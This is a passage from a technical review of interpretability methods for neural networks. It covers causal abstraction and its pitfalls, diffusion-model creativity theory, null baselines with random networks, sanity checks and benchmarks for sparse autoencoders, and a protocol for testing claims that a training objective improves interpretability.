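| Association: a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes the refusal |
| Intervention: changing the layer's activations makes refusals more common | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the model's refusal mechanism, and it will also work against new attacks |
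| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | The same change would work on other prompts |

The overlap scores in *GAN Dissection* are evidence only that certain units are associated with trees. The evidence that these units help to draw trees comes from switching them off and on. It would take further experiments to show that no other units could do the same.

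Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are comparatively easy to test in image generators, because a researcher can save a generator's random input and rerun it with one unit changed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder, because changing one layer alters every layer after it.

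A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a more ambitious claim, that a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, maps parts of the network's activations onto the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

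*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other person.

In a second sentence, the first person named is the giver. Copying that sentence's value of the variable into the algorithm's run on the Juana sentence changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". If the language model follows this algorithm, copying the matching part of its activations from the second sentence should make it answer "Kristi" too. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

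The variable may not correspond to any single unit, so researchers often train a reversible function φ to find it. They apply φ to the activations from both sentences, copy a few of the resulting numbers from one to the other, undo φ and run the rest of the model. Training adjusts φ to make the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, this test can match almost any network with almost any algorithm. Their proof assumes that:

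- one could in principle list all the possible inputs;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- for every possible answer, each layer has some state that produces it;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

Roughly, φ can act as a huge lookup table. Because the activations still identify the input exactly, a flexible enough φ can rearrange them so that every swap puts the network in a state that produces the algorithm's answer.

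The experiments went further than the theorem, since they found a match even in networks that could not do the task. With a flexible φ, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm in essentially every swap. Training φ had supplied behaviour that the models lacked, much as pruning did in some of the sparse circuits described earlier.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an old philosophical debate over arguments that almost any physical system could count as carrying out almost any computation. Philosophers had assumed that stricter causal and counterfactual requirements would block these arguments, but the theorem satisfies such requirements.

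The usual reply is to restrict φ. If φ can only rotate the activations, each variable has to correspond to one or more directions. With this restriction, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose roughly as the model's own ability to do the task improved. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along directions, and a rotation may miss a variable that is stored in some other way. Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for how flexible φ should be.

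Testing on new cases also helps. When the researchers trained the flexible φ on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. If φ had found a real variable for the order of the names, it should have worked on the new names too.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simple map can be misleading. Its example is a deliberately silly claim that a language model uses a person's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The model actually uses number, so it continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The paper then adds a unit that records gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

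Suppose this unit, g, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the model's number direction, n, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with two mixed coordinates, (g + n)/√2 and (g − n)/√2. We copy the first coordinate from the woman sentence into the man sentence, leave the second unchanged, and undo the rotation. In the man sentence, g has now gone from −3 to 0 and n from −1 to 2, so the model predicts "are". The swap has made gender affect the verb through a route the model never uses on its own.

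This example is easy to catch because the model says "is" after "woman" when nobody intervenes. The illusion is harder to detect when the proposed algorithm also predicts the model's ordinary answers. The researchers found such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting φ therefore removes the worst problem but doesn't guarantee that a successful swap shows how the model works.

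### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, instead predicted a network's pictures from theory. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from its training images as accurately as possible. A model that did this perfectly would only reproduce those images, because the closer a noisy picture came to one of them, the more strongly denoising would pull it toward that image. Real models generate new pictures, so something must keep them from this perfect solution.

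Kamb and Ganguli proposed two properties of convolutional networks as the explanation. The first is locality, meaning the change to a pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it. The second is equivariance, meaning the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output. They then derived the best possible denoiser with both properties.

Let u be the noisy patch around a pixel, let p₁, p₂, … be all the patches in the training images, and let a be the factor by which the noising procedure has shrunk the original picture. The best guess for the clean pixel is

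Σₖ wₖcₖ, where wₖ is proportional to exp(−‖u − apₖ‖² / 2(1 − a²)).

Here cₖ is the central pixel of patch k, and the weights add up to 1. Each pixel moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that most resemble its surroundings. Pixels far apart can move towards patches from different training images, so the picture is a mosaic. A model with equivariance alone could produce only shifted copies of its training images, while one with locality alone would have to take each patch from the same position in some training image.

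The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The formula can then generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The baseline is the perfect denoiser, which can only reproduce training images. A ResNet here is a small convolutional network with a limited field of view, and a U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it.

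| Images | ResNet, theory | ResNet, baseline | U-Net, theory | U-Net, baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The baseline matters because pictures of clothing are so alike that even the wrong theory reaches 0.80. The results on CIFAR-10 are much stronger evidence. For the U-Net on faces, the 0.90 comes from a version of the formula with locality but without equivariance, while the version with both reached 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every photograph, and the U-Net uses enough of the picture around each pixel to determine that pixel's position.

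The theory also explains a familiar kind of mistake, such as trousers with three legs. When little noise remains, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the two sides of the trousers form without any information about how many legs are already there. Starting from the same noise, the formula and the network sometimes both drew three legs.

The prediction depends partly on the trained network, because Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size for each noise level that best matched the network on a separate set of runs. They have no way to calculate it beforehand. All the pictures were small, and the fit was worse for a U-Net with attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the median r² for that network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. The attention network often produced a recognisable object where the prediction was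 a mosaic.

The formula describes what a network computes but not how its hidden units compute it, and the network need not store the training patches or compare them one by one. *GAN Dissection* has almost the opposite limitation, since it identified units that affect trees but could not predict a whole picture.

### Where the locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the network's limited field of view. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, present evidence that it comes from the images. As *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) explains, their formula chooses the pixels that matter by using the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for data with a given covariance Σ. With noise of variance σ², the filter is

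Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. When the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates the first pixel by giving its own noisy value a weight of 0.37 and its neighbour's a weight of 0.28. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. A distant pixel with a correlation of only 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.03 even when the noise variance is 1. The useful neighbourhood is therefore small and shrinks as the noise falls, even though nothing in the filter limits its field of view. Kamb and Ganguli saw the same shrinkage in their trained networks. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on this account by hiding parts of the data during training, which weakens some correlations and so changes the locality.

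In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them all from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly reproduced the training photographs, and one that shrinks it only twice produced badly distorted faces. Because all the versions were trained on the same photographs, the statistics of the data cannot explain these differences.

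Two more versions had the same field of view as the standard one, so its size cannot explain why their pictures differed either. One had fewer channels and drew blurry faces. The other treated the picture's opposite edges as if they were joined, and it placed parts of the face without regard to where they belong. However, 1,000 photographs is a small training set. In the earlier experiment by Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, a convolutional network and a transformer drew similar faces after training on 30,000, so the choice of architecture may matter less with more data.

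## Would a meaningless model have passed the same test?

An interpretability score means little until someone has found out what a meaningless model would score. Suppose a researcher changes one latent of a face generator and measures the effect on five properties, such as pose, lighting and age. Pose changes most, with 46 per cent of the total change, so the researcher names the latent "pose". This looks much better than 20 per cent, the share each property would have if the latent affected all five equally. But if chance divided the change among the properties, like a stick broken at four random points, the largest share would still average

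(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 0.46.

By this measure, the latent is no more selective than a random one. A null baseline provides the missing comparison by applying the same test to something deliberately meaningless. Sutter and colleagues used one when they matched an algorithm to language models with random weights.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time, which tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. If a researcher tests 10,000 regions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond even if none do.

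*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits, causal abstraction and heat maps of important inputs gave plausible results for networks with random weights. In its own example, a randomised version of BERT, an early language model, reads 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.

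A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because the information it found is real, even though it didn't come from training. A random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review.

The paper therefore compares a trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same analysis to B random networks, counts how many score at least as high as the trained one, and calculates

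p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

This test, run with 100 random networks, changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but no layer was reliably better than the random networks. Only the middle layers reliably beat the random networks at predicting parts of speech. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Its random networks kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the outputs of the random layers still explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers clearly beat this baseline, but the embeddings already contained much of the location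 information.

#### Which null to use

Random weights are only one option, and the choice depends on the claim:

- Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered at all.
- Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block mattered.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have learned any arbitrary labels equally well.
- Rotating a layer's activations at random tests whether its individual units are special. A linear probe would do just as well after the rotation, but a claim about single units should fail.
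- Using a partly trained copy tests whether the structure appeared early or late in training.

#### Explanations with uncertainty

Several incompatible explanations can all beat a null baseline. To deal with this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. The researcher has to specify which questions matter, which explanations to consider and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

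L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where the average is over questions q and D measures how far apart the two answers are.

In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. With B fixed at 0, the output still equals X, so a circuit containing only A explains the behaviour perfectly. So does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits gives no reason to choose one over the other.

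If a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is, but the circuit with only B predicts that the output will equal X. Only the circuit with both units correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. A researcher who hasn't run this experiment should report that either unit is enough, instead of picking one. The paper recommends reporting a set of explanations that fit, or a measure of uncertainty, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval. It exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

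### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on three meaningless versions of these models:

- the model as it was before training;
- a copy with every weight replaced by noise of matching mean and variance;
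- a similar copy that kept the trained parts that turn tokens into vectors and back.

A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge examples. The trained and random versions of the larger models had similar scores.

The researchers added a control that kept all the trained weights but replaced each token with fresh noise, so the same word had a different input each time. The control's features scored close to chance. The test could therefore detect complete nonsense, but it could not reliably distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

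A likely reason is that many features respond to a single token. A feature that is active only on "Monday" is easy to describe, and a random network responds to "Monday" consistently enough to produce such a feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random models it generally stayed low. SAEs may therefore find more abstract features in trained models, even though the average description score does not show it.

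### Planting the right answer

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether an SAE finds the features they planted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point combined about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

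They tested four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. Matryoshka also requires smaller portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

In the more realistic data, some features were active in about 6 per cent of points and others in only 3 per million. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent. At these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features supply about 59 per cent of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the planted features.

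Unequal frequencies explain only part of the poor recovery. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the directions.

These planted features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever", for example, can be active only if "dog" is. The features are still directions by construction, which is what SAEs are designed for, so an SAE design that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real language model.

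None of the designs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka came closest despite its poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which chooses features one at a time, reconstructed the data well without learning the true directions. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. The two groups used different settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so a design's rank may depend heavily on these choices.

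### Frozen sparse autoencoders

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made three baselines by restricting part of an SAE to random values and training the rest:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that rebuild the activations are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, random vectors determine what each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
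- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If a test score depends on learned features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these baselines. The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, averaged over three seeds. Each probe uses a single feature, and guessing would score 0.5.

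| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The paper's abstract compares trained SAEs with baselines on interpretability (description scores of 0.90 against 0.87), probing (0.72 against 0.69) and editing (0.72 against 0.73). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so together they make the baselines look stronger than any one of them is. Across 30 comparisons on three layers of two language models, full training was significantly better in 21 for probing and 20 for editing, though often by a small margin.

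#### Moving Paris to Japan

The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test of whether someone can change one fact in a language model without disturbing others. The researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some feature values from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result. A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

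A method that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on this average, because it fails the first part completely and passes the second. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, not far above that, while full training reached 0.720. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. These similar scores are weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones, because none of the versions did much better than leaving the model alone.

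#### Can a baseline near its random start still learn?

The soft-frozen decoder is arguably not meaningless, because it can learn. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can turn that part in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, nearly 30 times as much.

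Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. This rules out a close match for nearly all features, but a partial match may be enough for editing. Their results with tighter limits help settle whether it is.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest learned part | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
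| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The objection is largely right about the editing result, because editing gets worse as training is allowed to change the directions less. It does not explain the probing result, which is no worse when the directions are fixed. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will probably correlate with a concept by chance.

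Even when the decoder is fully frozen, the encoder is trained, and its input comes from a trained language model. This baseline therefore tests what learning the directions adds, whereas the random transformers of Heap and colleagues test what training the language model adds. An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose" a model's internal mechanisms. The later version presents the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a conclusion about SAEs, which fits the evidence better.

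### Testing the tests

Researchers usually compare SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes RAVEL. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether six of SAEBench's scores are repeatable, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with planted ground truth.

To measure repeatability, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For single-feature probing on SAEBench's usual five datasets, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to count as reliably different. In the earlier table, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029. Those scores were averaged over three seeds, so the comparison is more precise than one between two single runs, but the scores may still be close partly because the test is too imprecise to separate them.

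Two scores failed more seriously:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, because they always coincided in its training examples. The test switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features that matter most for detecting one class, such as a profession. It measures how much more this harms the probe for that class than the probes for other classes.

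When the tests switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 features.

To compare the metrics with planted truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built a perfect one from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, SCR's rank correlation with feature recovery was −0.64, so SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score lower. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was −0.03, practically zero.

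Probing agreed with the planted truth much better, with a correlation of 0.70 when a single SAE feature had to detect a single planted one. But the test became too easy when the probe could use 16 SAE features. Nearly every trained SAE then scored above 0.99, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The most reliable score overall was sae-probes, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Two single runs had to differ by only 0.004 for the score to tell them apart. It distinguished SAEs of clearly different designs but was less reliable for close variants of one design. On several other scores, including SCR and TPP at some settings, the best of four such variants was different for each of three training seeds. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the description scores against planted truth, because the artificial features have no meaning in words and there is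 no language model to edit.

### A protocol for "objective A made this model more interpretable"

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with many of the right controls. They measured how often an SAE feature that is active on a text remains active on a paraphrase of it. They varied the dictionary size and the number of features a TopK SAE may use per input, and trained three seeds for every combination. Raising the number of features per input from 32 to 128 reduced the average rate at which rare features remained active from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made a difference of only about 2 points. They then designed a training objective to fix the problem and tested it on texts they had not used to choose it. Rare features remained active 8.83 percentage points more often, with reconstruction close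 to the original.

The same approach can test a broader claim. Suppose a developer says that objective A made a face generator's latents more interpretable, and that the latents have a standard Gaussian prior. An experiment could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the measure before training. Here it could be the share from the opening example: change one latent by a set amount and record how much of the total change goes to the property in its name. The developer should also fix the list of properties and the smallest improvement worth claiming. Someone who tries ten independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one.
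2. Plant the factors. Train the first models on computer-drawn faces with known pose, lighting, age, smile and hair colour, so that anyone can check the latents against the truth. Photographs come afterwards.
3. Match the loss. Train models with and without A on the same data, with the same architecture and equal effort spent on tuning, and compare models that predict new faces equally well. Otherwise A might look better only because its models draw less varied faces. If A needs more computation to reach that loss, report the extra cost.
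4. Use several seeds. If A has no effect, all three of its runs will still beat all three ordinary runs 1 time in 20. With five runs of each, the chance falls to 1 in 252.
5. Add a random null. Rotate each finished model's latents at random, as in the rotation argument, and then name and score the new latents in the same way. The distribution of faces stays the same, so the rotated copy isolates the effect of the original axes. A network with random weights would be less useful here, because it would not draw faces.
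6. Test a held-out intervention. Name the latents on one set of faces, write down what each change should do, and then make the changes on different faces. These should include kinds that were missing from the first set, such as profiles.

If the developer also claims that A gives the same latents on every run, the agreement between seeds needs its own baseline. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu compared the directions of separately trained SAEs, using random dictionaries as the baseline. In a small transformer that had learned arithmetic, the average similarity between best-matching directions eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. A similarity of about 0.3 would therefore have been no better than chance. Reconstruction had settled by the 20th pass through the data, but the agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, so stopping when the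 loss levels off can make a method look less repeatable than it is.

Suppose the models trained with A average 0.70 on the chosen measure and the ordinary ones average 0.60. If rotated copies of both kinds average 0.48, the gain comes from the directions of A's latents, and the claim stands. If rotated copies of A's models average 0.58 and rotated copies of the ordinary ones average 0.48, A has the same 0.10 advantage even with random axes. A may have made the faces vary in fewer ways, in which case its latents are no better aligned with the named properties than the ordinary models' latents.
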